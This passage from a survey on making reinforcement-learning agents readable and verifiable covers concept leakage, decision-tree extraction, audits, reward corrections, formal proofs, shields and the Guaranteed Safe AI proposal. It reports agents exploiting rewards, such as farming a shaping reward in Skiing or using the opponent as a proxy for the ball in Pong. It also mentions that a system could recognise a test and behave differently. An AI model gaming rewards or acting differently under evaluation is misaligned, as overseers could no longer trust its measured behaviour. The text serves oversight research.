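Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not all leakage is a defect. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so preventing leakage lowers a model's accuracy. In his view, leakage is benign if training also makes the model perform well when someone replaces all its concepts with their true values. The drawer robot shows why this argument is appealing, since without leakage it could not stop for people.

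I think the better remedy for an overseer is to add a variable called "person near". Espinosa Zarlenga would rightly answer that nobody can list every concept in advance. He also argues that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks, but I find this less convincing. A strict bottleneck with missing concepts will make mistakes, but a person can trace each one to the state. Benign leakage keeps the model correctable but doesn't make it readable.

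### Slots that contain parts of other objects

The same problem can arise in slots. A slot for the cube may also contain the gripper's position, and a policy that seems to attend only to the cube would then also react to the gripper. The usual slot metrics can't detect this because they compare outlines. A slot with a perfect outline can still contain information about neighbouring objects, especially if its features come from a large pretrained network that mixes information from across the image.

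An experimenter can build a check on the idea behind the ICL score by training one probe to predict the gripper's position from the cube's slot and another to predict it from the cube's true properties. If the first probe is clearly more accurate, the slot holds information that belongs to the gripper. A more direct test is to move only the gripper in a simulator and see whether the cube's slot changes. The particles in DLPWM that shifted before the arm touched the cube would be good candidates for this test.

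### A tree that acts and a tree that only imitates

In Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots, a decision tree extracted from the network replaces it and plays the game. Because the tree is now the policy, a person who reads it can see what actually causes each action, even if the tree copied the network imperfectly. Other methods leave the network in control and use a tree only to describe it.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) takes this approach for Atari games. It runs a trained network for 1,000 episodes, compresses each observation into 16 learned features, and fits a tree to the network's actions. The tree's fidelity is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the network.

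A high fidelity score can mean very little when a network mostly repeats one action. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues imitated, in *MsPacman*, always took the same action, so a tree with no conditions would copy it perfectly. If a network stays still 90% of the time, a tree that always outputs "stay" has a fidelity of 90%. The score needs to be compared with the fidelity of a tree that always chooses the network's most common action.

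The average also doesn't show where the disagreements are. At 99% fidelity, the tree disagrees with the original policy on about 10 steps in a 1,000-step episode, and those steps could decide the game. VIPER's weighting addresses this problem.

Even perfect agreement between the tree and the network doesn't show why the network chooses its actions. In Pong, the opponent's paddle tracks the ball so closely that a tree that follows the ball could match a network that follows the opponent almost everywhere. An overseer would then wrongly conclude that the network follows the ball. The tree and the network would act differently only in situations that the recordings don't contain. ReShap's tree is also limited because its 16 features have no given names.

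### A procedure for testing an agent

The tests below first check how the agent's components are connected, then what its variables mean. Where possible, the experimenter should compare action probabilities rather than sampled actions, because a random choice between two actions can look like a change in the policy.

1. **Trace the inputs.** List everything that reaches the action selector, including any hidden memory. If the selector receives only the readable state, there is no side channel at that point.

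2. **Hold the state fixed and vary the pixels.** Record the state at one moment and force the agent to use it while showing it frames from other moments. The earlier frames have to vary too if the agent has memory. Any change in the action probabilities proves that there is a side channel. No change clears the agent only for the frames in the test, and says nothing about leakage, because the values in the fixed state keep whatever they carry.

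3. **Remove the residual.** Replace it with the residual from an unrelated moment, and record both the share of unchanged actions and the return. In BlendRL, the equivalent is to set $\beta$ to zero. If most actions stay the same but the return collapses, the agent relies on its side channel in a few decisive situations. For a language-model agent, the experimenter can accept only actions that come from the planner.

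4. **Edit one variable and compare the action with a prediction.** Write down the expected action first. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the "in range" concept to be true, their robots became much more likely to tag, as the name suggests. If nothing happens, the policy may ignore the variable in that situation or get the same information elsewhere. An unexpected action may mean that the label is wrong, but it may also mean that the edit created an impossible state. Someone who moves the ball in a SCoBot's state must also update every distance to it.

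5. **Supply the true values.** If the agent gets worse, its policy was using something in the predicted values that the true ones don't contain. Simulators make this test cheap, because they know the true state.

6. **Round the values.** In the drawer example, 0.80 and 0.95 both become 1, and the robot stops noticing people. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes predicting from rounded concepts as an improvised limit on information. A drop in return suggests leakage, but a network may also do badly because it has never seen an exact 0 or 1. Retraining the selector on rounded values separates the two explanations. Positions need some precision, so rounding them to whole pixels is fairer than reducing them to yes or no.

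7. **Shuffle the state.** Give the agent the state from a random other moment. If it still plays well, either a side channel supplies the information or the policy hardly uses the state. The second possibility is real. On physical robots, the tag agent without concepts won 35% of its games by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

*Prism* randomized the Go agent's moves rather than its concepts. For the most common concept, which covers 33% of positions, this lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points, far less than for C16, which is half as common. These results show in which positions good moves matter most, but not whether the concept causes the moves. Testing that would require changing the concept's number and leaving the rest of the agent free to respond.

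## Reading the agent and correcting it

If every decision passes through the readable state, an overseer can read the policy itself and look for unintended rules. In the best-documented case, Delfosse and colleagues found a shortcut in Pong that, by their account, nobody had noticed before, even though Pong is one of the most heavily studied games in the field.

### An audit of a Pong agent

The audited agent was an unguided SCoBot trained on the full list of features. It played better than a human on average, so its score did not indicate a fault.

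To read a decision, the researchers picked a moment in a game and followed the path through the agent's decision tree, from the first comparison to the action. The comparisons on that path used the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

The tree did not show why such an odd rule wins games. The researchers found the reason by watching the opponent, which the game moves up and down to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, this produced the 99.6% correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's, so an agent that copies the opponent's height also stays level with the ball.

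Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting pixel agents, had not revealed this. They colour the parts of an image that most influence the agent's action. For pixel agents trained with two different algorithms, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are what a sensible player would watch. But a map can't show how the agent uses an object. An agent that looks at the opponent to aim its shots can produce the same map as one that uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball.

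To test the suspicion they had formed from reading the SCoBot, the researchers built an altered game in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play. The pixel agents have no tree to read, so the only evidence that they use the shortcut is their result in the altered game.

Hiding an object also gives the agent an input it never saw in training, which could disrupt even an agent that relies little on the opponent. A second altered game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Suppose the opponent stops at a height of 60 pixels while its shot is heading for 150. An agent that copies the opponent will wait 90 pixels from where the ball arrives, more than five times the height of its paddle. Delfosse and colleagues cite both altered games as evidence against trusting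 the maps.

The correction was to delete the opponent from the object list and retrain. The new agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. They won points without seeing it by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

### Pruning concepts

Delfosse and colleagues call this kind of correction concept pruning. They dropped whole properties and relations for every guided agent. A person can also stop the software from computing a relation for a certain pair of objects, or remove actions that are useless in the game.

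In Pong, pruning only the distance between the two paddles would probably not have been enough, because the policy begins as a neural network, which can compute that distance from the two positions. Removing the opponent from the list prevents this, because the network no longer receives the opponent's position.

Pruning can also lower scores. In Boxing, the guided agents scored 69.0 and the unguided ones 97.1. The designers had removed the boxers' position history, speed and velocity, so a single state no longer showed which way either boxer was moving. This loss of motion information is a likely cause of the lower score, but Delfosse and colleagues didn't restore the features one at a time to see which mattered. In Seaquest, however, the guided agents scored 2,411 and the unguided ones 1,055.

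These corrections do not take effect immediately. When a radiologist overwrites a concept in the knee model, the model outputs a new grade at once, but a pruned SCoBot has to learn a new policy, which takes hours even for these games.

### Rewards written over named relations

Sometimes the state is fine and the reward is at fault. Because the relations in a SCoBot have names, a person can use them to write an additional reward:

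$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, g.$$

Here $g$ runs over the relations in the current state, and $\alpha_g$ is a weight that the person chooses. For example, a negative weight on the distance to the ball penalizes the agent for being far from it.

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, and the agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The new reward gives 10 points for every ten pixels the agent moves in the correct direction along a floor, and 2 points for every ten pixels it moves up. The correct direction alternates between left and right from floor to floor. Pacing back and forth earns nothing, because the steps one way cancel the steps the other way. The guided agents completed the level, but the pixel agents and the unguided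 SCoBots did not.

Delfosse and colleagues blame the original reward, because punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey. But in their own results, the guided agents, which climbed, averaged 4,050 points, while the unguided ones averaged 2,777. The unguided agents may simply have found an easy source of points early on and never explored far enough to find a better one. A different reward helps in either case, but if the problem is too little exploration, a designer might also try making the agent explore more.

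Skiing shows how easily a correction can go wrong. The agent has to ski between pairs of flags, but the game gives the large reward for doing so only at the end. The researchers first added an earlier reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and keep collecting it. They then added a reward for downhill speed. With the final version, the agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. The paper describes this as reaching human scores, but the average is about 83% of the way from the random score to the human one.

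A reward can also remove the Pong shortcut without hiding the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues gave some agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. An untrained agent then won a point about every 820 steps, instead of every 2,230 without the extra reward, and the trained agents did not rely on the opponent. Unlike hiding the opponent, this correction still lets the agent use the opponent's position to aim.

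People who already knew the games chose all of these corrections. They knew that a Pong player should watch the ball and that the joey is on the top floor. The Kangaroo reward also depends on which floor the player is on, which isn't in the agent's state, so somebody had to write code to compute it from the player's vertical position. In a less familiar task, an overseer might read the same kind of rule and see nothing wrong with it.

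A correction can be written in English instead of code. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn an English description of a policy into a decision tree, which reinforcement learning then improves. The translated tree exactly matched the intended one for 87% of descriptions in a taxi task and 81% in a highway driving task. When the trees differ, the writer can read the translated one and notice the mistake. The descriptions were unusually easy to translate, because participants had drawn their trees before describing them.

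### Can people predict what the agent will do?

The researchers who built the agent read the Pong tree themselves, which doesn't show whether anyone else can read such a policy. User studies usually test this through simulatability, by showing participants a policy and a situation and asking which action the agent will take.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules to try in order, and a neural network with weights simplified for calculation by hand. Participants used each policy to work out the action for five states. They rated the tree and the list as clearly more usable and interpretable than the network, and they finished faster with both. The order of their times was very consistent, with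 a test statistic of 26 out of a possible 30 for 15 people and three policies. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how often the answers were right. People can answer quickly and confidently but still be wrong, so the study is better evidence that people prefer trees than that they understand them.

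Tambwekar and colleagues did measure correct predictions, in a larger online study with 231 participants. Each participant first saw a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. They then watched four short clips and predicted the car's next actions from five options. After that they did the same tasks again, this time with an explanation of the policy in one of four formats:

- a decision tree
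- a program made of if-else statements
- a description in ordinary English
- a simplified and indented version of that description

Participants answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the ordinary text. The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. A participant who was wrong with a confidence of 0.4 before the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.8 after it gains 1.2 points on that question. Participants scored 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the simplified text.

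The participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest format to use, and one of them called it "functionally useless". An overseer who chose a format based on these ratings would have picked the one that helped participants less.

Participants with little background in computer science made better predictions with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, so the average advantage of trees may come mostly from people who had seen something like them before. The same policy drove the car in both versions of the introductory video, but participants who saw it reach the finish line had a better attitude towards the explanation than those who saw it crash, although their predictions were no better.

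These policies were small trees, at most four levels deep, with named conditions about nearby cars. Qian and colleagues set a harder task in their 2026 study of *MsPacman*. They gave 50 people a tree that ReShap had extracted from a pixel agent, asked for the action in four situations, and then asked how far they trusted the tree. The paper charts the distributions of answers, times and ratings, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether this tree is easier to read than anything else.

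The published questions also don't fit the published tree. The tree's first comparison uses feature 13, but the questions supply only features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could follow the tree past that comparison. The values in the questions are in the thousands, while those in the paper's worked example are below 20. The participants may have used an earlier version of the tree, but as it stands the study provides very little evidence about whether people can read such policies.

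Even a correct trace would have explained little, because ReShap's features have no names. Qian and colleagues had a language model put one decision into words, and its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is accurate but doesn't indicate where the ghosts are. The same method produced a much more readable tree for a lunar lander, where the state consists of physical quantities. In one example, the tree fires the main engine after checking that the craft is falling quickly and isn't rotating too far to one side, which an engineer can assess.

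### Predicting an action and finding a fault

In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues had to notice that a rule was wrong even though it had produced good results in every game so far, which is harder than predicting one action.

An experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) comes closer to that job. They showed 62 people, some trained in formal methods, specifications written in a temporal logic, a precise notation for statements such as "the agent always stays away from the enemy until it has the flag". The participants judged whether each specification would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on faulty ones, which an overseer most needs to catch, than on valid ones. People who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

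These results concern specifications rather than policies, and temporal logic is harder to read than a small tree, so people may find mistakes in SCoBots more easily than the results suggest. But the results show that people can miss a mistake even when what they read has a precise meaning and named variables. None of the tree studies asked participants to look for mistakes. An informative next experiment would be to show people the unguided Pong tree, without any hint, and count how many notice that it ignores the ball.

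### Measuring readability without participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for proxies that a computer can measure. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two, based on two meanings of simulatability. The time a policy takes to compute one action is a proxy for the effort of following a single decision by hand, and the size of its code in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

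Neither number means much if the policies run on different software. A network library may carry out thousands of multiplications with one fast instruction, and a call such as `policy.predict(s)` is one line however large the policy is. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time, then run all the programs on the same kind of processor. Without this step, small and large policies of the same type got almost the same readings.

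They give the unfolded version of a linear policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position $p$ and velocity $v$, the program computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575,\\
\text{coast} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63,\\
\text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054,
\end{aligned}
$$

and picks the action with the highest value. Near the bottom of the valley, at $p = -0.5$, a car that is standing still gets 0.09 for left, −0.53 for coast and 0.44 for right, so the program pushes it to the right. If the car is rolling left at $v = -0.02$, the values are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes it to the left. The policy mostly pushes the car the way it is already rolling, which is how the car builds up speed. Anyone can do these six multiplications, but the rule appears only after trying several states.

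Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 such policies by distilling trained networks into linear policies, small networks, ordinary decision trees and oblique trees, which compare weighted sums of variables with a threshold. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by code size.

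A decision tree follows only one path for each action, whereas a network uses all its weights. With 20 inputs, six actions and two hidden layers of 16 units, a network needs $20 \times 16 + 16 \times 16 + 16 \times 6 = 672$ multiplications per action. A balanced tree with 127 comparisons makes seven of them per action, but a person who wants to know the whole policy has to read all 127.

Earlier user studies support these measures because they also found trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies mostly concerned classifiers, and Kohler and colleagues didn't compare their measurements with how well people performed when reading the same policies. Both measures also ignore what the variables mean. Replacing the name `opponent_height` with `s7` makes the program shorter and improves its readability score, although a person will understand less of it. ReShap's unnamed features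 wouldn't worsen its score on either measure.

An earlier method interprets a neural network without converting it into another form. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, train a decision tree for each neuron in a small robot controller to predict the neuron's response from the robot's state. Each path through a tree describes a behaviour, such as moving forward at high speed. They count a network as more interpretable if each neuron corresponds to one such behaviour.

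Wang and colleagues compared three versions of this idea with the length of the resulting explanations and the number of separate concepts in them. On simple control tasks, one version had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 with these quantities, while the other two had correlations close to zero. Both quantities are themselves computed, and nobody knows how well even the best version predicts what a person would understand.

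### What readability costs in reward

Kohler and colleagues used their measures to test whether a more readable policy must perform worse, and found that it depends on the task. On Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and the best compromise was a small network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and some simpler policies solved the game while the most complex ones tested did not. In Seaquest, no distilled policy reached the target score.

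The Pong result shows that, among small copies of a good player, a compact tree can be a better copy than a small network. It doesn't show that making a policy readable improves it in general, because the largest student network had only two layers of 16 units and all the students had learned from a much larger network that could already play. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity prevents a policy from fitting accidental details, which is plausible for a game with a simple solution.

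The number of variables in the state seems to affect a policy's readability most. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability of good policies from seven attributes of the environment. State size accounted for 81% of the model's weighting when readability was measured by computing time, and 36% when it was measured by code size. The Pong state contains 20 numbers and the Seaquest state 180. The pattern is rough because there were only 16 environments, and those with large states are also harder in other ways. But it fits experience with SCoBots, where each additional object adds relations for the policy to process.

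Silva and colleagues directly measured how much reward an agent can lose in the last step towards readability. They trained "soft" trees, in which every node mixes its two branches according to a weighted sum of all the inputs. Such trees can be trained with gradients but are hard to read. To get a readable tree, they kept only the input with the largest weight at each node and replaced the mixing with a yes-or-no choice between the branches. The table shows average rewards.

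| Task | Network | Soft tree | Readable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 |
| Tracking wildfires | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

For balancing a pole, the conversion to a readable tree barely lowered the score, and for tracking wildfires, the readable tree still did much better than the network. For Lunar Lander, the conversion turned a good policy into a bad one. Participants in the user study gave the readable policies good ratings, but the policies they read were for the pole task, where the conversion lowered performance least.

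### How size defeats reading

A tree can keep its score by growing, but it then becomes too large for people to read. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Pong has 769 nodes, made up of 384 comparisons and 385 endings. If it is well balanced, following one decision takes only about nine comparisons. But checking that the tree never moves the paddle away from a nearby ball could require looking at all 385 endings, which would take a little over an hour at ten seconds each. The tree for the running robot has 4,879 endings, which would take more than 13 hours, and the person checking it would have to remember how they fit together.

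When a decision tree is too large to read, the usual response is to show people a smaller one. Qian and colleagues draw their trees only three levels deep, with at most eight leaves, but the returns they report come from the full trees. The drawings only summarize the policy, and the comparisons they omit can change the agent's action. If an overseer needs to rely on the small tree, that tree should choose the agent's actions, and its own returns should be reported.

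Single examples have a related weakness. The Pong rule was easy to spot because the path through the tree was short and the agent used the faulty rule all the time. A fault that affects one in 385 endings would appear only if someone looked at the right moment. An overseer can improve the odds by choosing moments such as the last steps before a lost point, rather than sampling at random.

### What the state leaves out

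Even a short tree over well-named variables doesn't show why the agent learned a rule. In Pong, the researchers had to study the opponent to learn why comparing paddles works. They also suggest that the agent relied on the opponent rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen and is therefore less reliable. This is doubtful, because this agent received object positions from the game's memory and never saw the screen. Nobody tested the explanation by training an agent on a version without flicker. A designer who accepted it might try to correct the agent by repairing the ball's detector and leave the shortcut in place.

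Reading the agent also can't reveal a variable that nobody named. In a tree for *MsPacman* with no variables for the maze walls, the walls could show up only as unexplained thresholds on the player's position. An overseer would see that the tree splits at a horizontal position of 74, but not that there is a wall there. A variable with leakage is worse, because its name looks like a complete explanation.

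A tree also assigns an action to every possible state, including those that never came up during training. In ordinary games of Pong, the opponent is almost always near the ball's height, so the training data contain hardly any evidence about what to do when it isn't. Qian and colleagues print the number of training examples at each leaf, such as 76,141 for one in *MsPacman*, which is useful because a leaf with only a dozen examples is suspect. The counts would not have exposed the Pong shortcut, however, because thousands of ordinary moments support the rule that compares the paddles, and the same rule also applies when the opponent stands still.

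## Proving properties of the agent

A person would need more than an hour to read all 385 leaves of the large Pong tree, but a computer can check them in seconds. Verification here means proving that no state in a given set leads to a forbidden action or outcome. The proof covers every state in the set, including any that never came up in training, whereas testing covers only the states somebody tried.

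*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of property. The first concerns a single decision, such as "if an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot never drives forward", and can be proved from the policy alone. The second concerns what happens over time, such as "the robot never hits an obstacle", so a proof also needs a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions. Both kinds must be stated precisely, which is easy with a variable for the distance to the obstacle but close to impossible with pixel values.

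### A proof by hand

Here is a made-up three-branch policy for Pong. Let $d$ be the number of pixels the ball is below the centre of the paddle, negative if the ball is above it.

- If $d$ is more than 4, the paddle moves down 6 pixels.
- If $d$ is less than −4, the paddle moves up 6 pixels.
- Otherwise, the paddle stays where it is.

The dynamics model is one line:

$$d' = d + v - u.$$

Here $u$ is the paddle's movement and $v$ is the ball's, which can be anything from −4 to 4 at each step. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it hits the ball if $d$ is between −8 and 8. We want to prove that if $d$ starts in that band, it never leaves.

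| Branch | $d$ before | $u$ | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move down | 4 to 8 | 6 | −6 to 6 |
| Move up | −8 to −4 | −6 | −6 to 6 |
| Stay | −4 to 4 | 0 | −8 to 8 |

All three results are inside the band. The same argument applies to every later step, so the ball never gets away from the paddle. A set of states that the agent can't leave, like this band, is called an invariant.

The 8-pixel threshold in earlier examples would fail this check. If the ball is 8 pixels below the paddle and moving down by 4, the paddle stays still and the ball ends up 12 pixels below it.

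A solver tries to refute the property by searching for values of $d$ and $v$ for which $d$ starts inside the band and ends outside it. If no such values exist, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver returns them as a counterexample. If the ball can move 5 pixels per step, for example, the solver could return $d = 4$ and $v = 5$, which leads to $d' = 9$. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 repairs the policy, and a second run would prove that the property holds.

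### What VIPER's trees could prove

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check decision trees that VIPER had trained to imitate neural networks. They had no dynamics model for Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. Its state has five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the agent never loses.

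Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The researchers could fix this by either adding one comparison at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 proved that the agent never loses with either change. Each check took less than 5 seconds. The original network didn't fail in that situation, but they had no way of knowing whether it failed in others.

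Their other proofs were narrower. In cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree with one comparison keeps the pole up. But the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright instead of just not falling. A tree with a perfect score was not stable, and neither was the network it had copied. They then trained another tree to copy a controller from classical control theory, and proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree is stable near the balanced position.

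For Atari Pong itself, only robustness could be checked, because that doesn't require a dynamics model. For a given state, the method finds the nearest state in which the tree acts differently. On the 769-node tree, this took less than 2.9 seconds for each of five states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For a neural network, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

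Kohler and colleagues object that comparing these times means comparing two very different solvers as well as two kinds of policy. Comparing two trees is fairer. The 7,967-node tree copied without VIPER's weights took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so the smaller tree is clearly easier to check.

Programs allow similar proofs. Verma and colleagues proved that their driving program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next, provided that recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006. Most of that bound comes from the response to changing engine speed, which can contribute about $48.79 \times 0.006 \approx 0.29$, and from switching between the two target speeds, which adds $3.97 \times 0.04 \approx 0.16$. The proof does not show that the car stays on the track, because it includes no model of the car's motion.

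### From ten steps to two hundred

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show that a ten-step proof can be weak evidence that a policy will keep working. They tested six tree-based policies that scored almost perfectly on cart-pole and pass the ten-step check. They could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and verified one for only 27. For another, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 from which the policy fails before step 200. A test of 1,000 games would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a state.

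Their verifier starts with a box that contains all possible starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the policy takes a single action in each piece. It then moves every piece one step forward with the dynamics model, draws a new box around each result, and repeats. If no box ever leaves the safe region, the policy is certainly safe. A box that does leave may be a false alarm, because the new boxes can be slightly too large.

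VESPA also uses the counterexamples for training. It traces each failure back to earlier states, starts half of the new practice episodes from those states, and verifies the retrained tree. The table compares this with the same procedure when episodes start only from ordinary starting states. In the mountain-car task, "proven" means that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps.

| | Before | Trained on counterexamples | Ordinary retraining |
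|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, average steps proven | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole, average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car, runs fully proven | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car, average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On mountain car, obtaining the proof did not lower the reward. On cart-pole, the policies with longer proofs scored worse, perhaps because the practice episodes ended at step 200 while the score is measured over 500 steps. No cart-pole policy was proven safe for all 200 steps, and in 40 of the 48 runs trained on counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory. This is a serious limit because cart-pole has only four state variables. Each cut creates more boxes, and a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring branch splits again.

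A solver can also design the tree instead of checking an existing one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches all trees up to a given depth for the one with the highest value, such as the probability of reaching a goal. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) fixes the number of nodes and uses the solver to find which variable each node tests, the threshold, and how the nodes connect. Both methods start from a mathematical model of the environment.

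Even when an agent's policy is a neural network, an overseer with a readable state can prove some useful things about individual decisions. According to Marzari and colleagues, tools for verifying single decisions are the most mature, while scale remains the main obstacle for properties that span many steps. Some tools map all the inputs for which a network picks an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds.

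### Shields

A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If a symbolic model marks the action as unsafe, the shield blocks it and a safe action takes its place.

The Pong model is enough to build a shield, which allows an action only if $d'$ stays between −8 and 8 for every possible movement of the ball. If the ball is 6 pixels below the paddle, staying still could leave the ball 10 pixels below, so the shield allows only moving down. If the ball is 3 pixels below, staying still and moving down are both safe, so the policy can take either action.

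A shield can give a guarantee regardless of where the proposed action came from, even for an agent with a severe side channel or a network that plays from pixels, as long as the shield's own state is correct. But an overseer still doesn't know why the agent acts as it does.

The designer has to prove that the shield always leaves at least one safe action. The usual method works backwards from the forbidden states. It marks them, then marks any state where every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to mark. Four variables with 100 values each give 100 million states. Marzari and colleagues report that shields of this kind have worked mainly in small, discrete environments.

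*MoËT* (2019) describes an early alternative in which a program imitates the neural policy and acts as its shield. Saulières describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which the search for a provably safe program also uses counterexamples. Each counterexample is a starting state from which the current program is not yet proven safe.

### Counterexamples for a language model

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) have a language model write a function that estimates how far any state is from the goal. The agent always moves to a state with a lower estimate. This strategy, called hill climbing, fails if the agent reaches a state from which no move lowers the estimate. They check the property that no path the agent could take leads to such a state, and they give the language model counterexamples to it.

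A checker follows these paths on a set of training tasks. Suppose it reaches a state with an estimate of 5, and the three possible next states have estimates of 5, 6 and 7. The checker stops and sends that state and all four estimates to the language model, which then rewrites the function.

Pereira and colleagues tested this on ten planning domains, with three runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 3.4 attempts per run, compared with a fixed 25 for an earlier method that keeps the best-scoring function. Evaluating the attempts took 10.75 minutes per domain, while the earlier method's paper reports 206.25 CPU-hours. Counterexamples had not helped the language model in Aguilar Martín's chess experiment, but that model had to discover a missing rule, while the model in this test had the complete rules of every domain.

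Every run ended with a function that passed the checks, but passing them does not prove the property. The checker spends at most 30 seconds on each task and counts a timeout as a pass. It also examines only the training tasks, so hill climbing is not guaranteed to work on new ones. Still, the property held on nearly all of the 900 test tasks, most of which were larger than the training tasks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

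Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

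The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter for the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for proof on the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. The estimate would no longer hold if people started to drive more aggressively around such cars. A system could also recognize a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

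The world model matters most to an overseer, because a specification such as "no action injures a person" cannot be checked without a prediction of what each action does. Mistakes in the model are also the hardest to notice, since verification assumes the model is correct. People therefore need to be able to audit it. They can do this if the model is a set of planning operators or a short program, but not if it is a network that predicts unnamed codes.

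Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for the situations that matter. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection with a definition that lets the verifier use many possible world models at once and lets a model deliberately include more outcomes than can really occur, as a precaution.

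In the Pong example, letting the ball move anywhere from −4 to 4 pixels at each step covers every bounce without a model of the walls. But if a more cautious model allows up to 6 pixels in either direction, no policy with the same three moves can guarantee a hit. With the ball 3 pixels below the paddle, staying could leave it 9 pixels below, and moving down could leave it 9 pixels above. A model of a city or a hospital that allows for everything that could happen could easily rule out every useful action.

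A separate objection is that specifications need a formal definition of harm, and there is no agreed one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several specifications together, or defining harm separately for each setting. This seems workable for a robot arm with a fixed workspace, where "harm" can mean touching a person with more than a certain force. It is much less convincing for an AI system that gives advice or writes software.

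The third objection is scale, and so far the evidence supports it. VESPA's verifier ran out of memory with four variables, and Marzari and colleagues list unknown dynamics, rare events over long periods and agents with memory as open problems. Verifying a small shield around a large AI system would be far easier than verifying the system itself, but someone would still have to write the shield's world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. No published guarantee appears to cover a general-purpose AI system yet.

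### Two assumptions behind every proof

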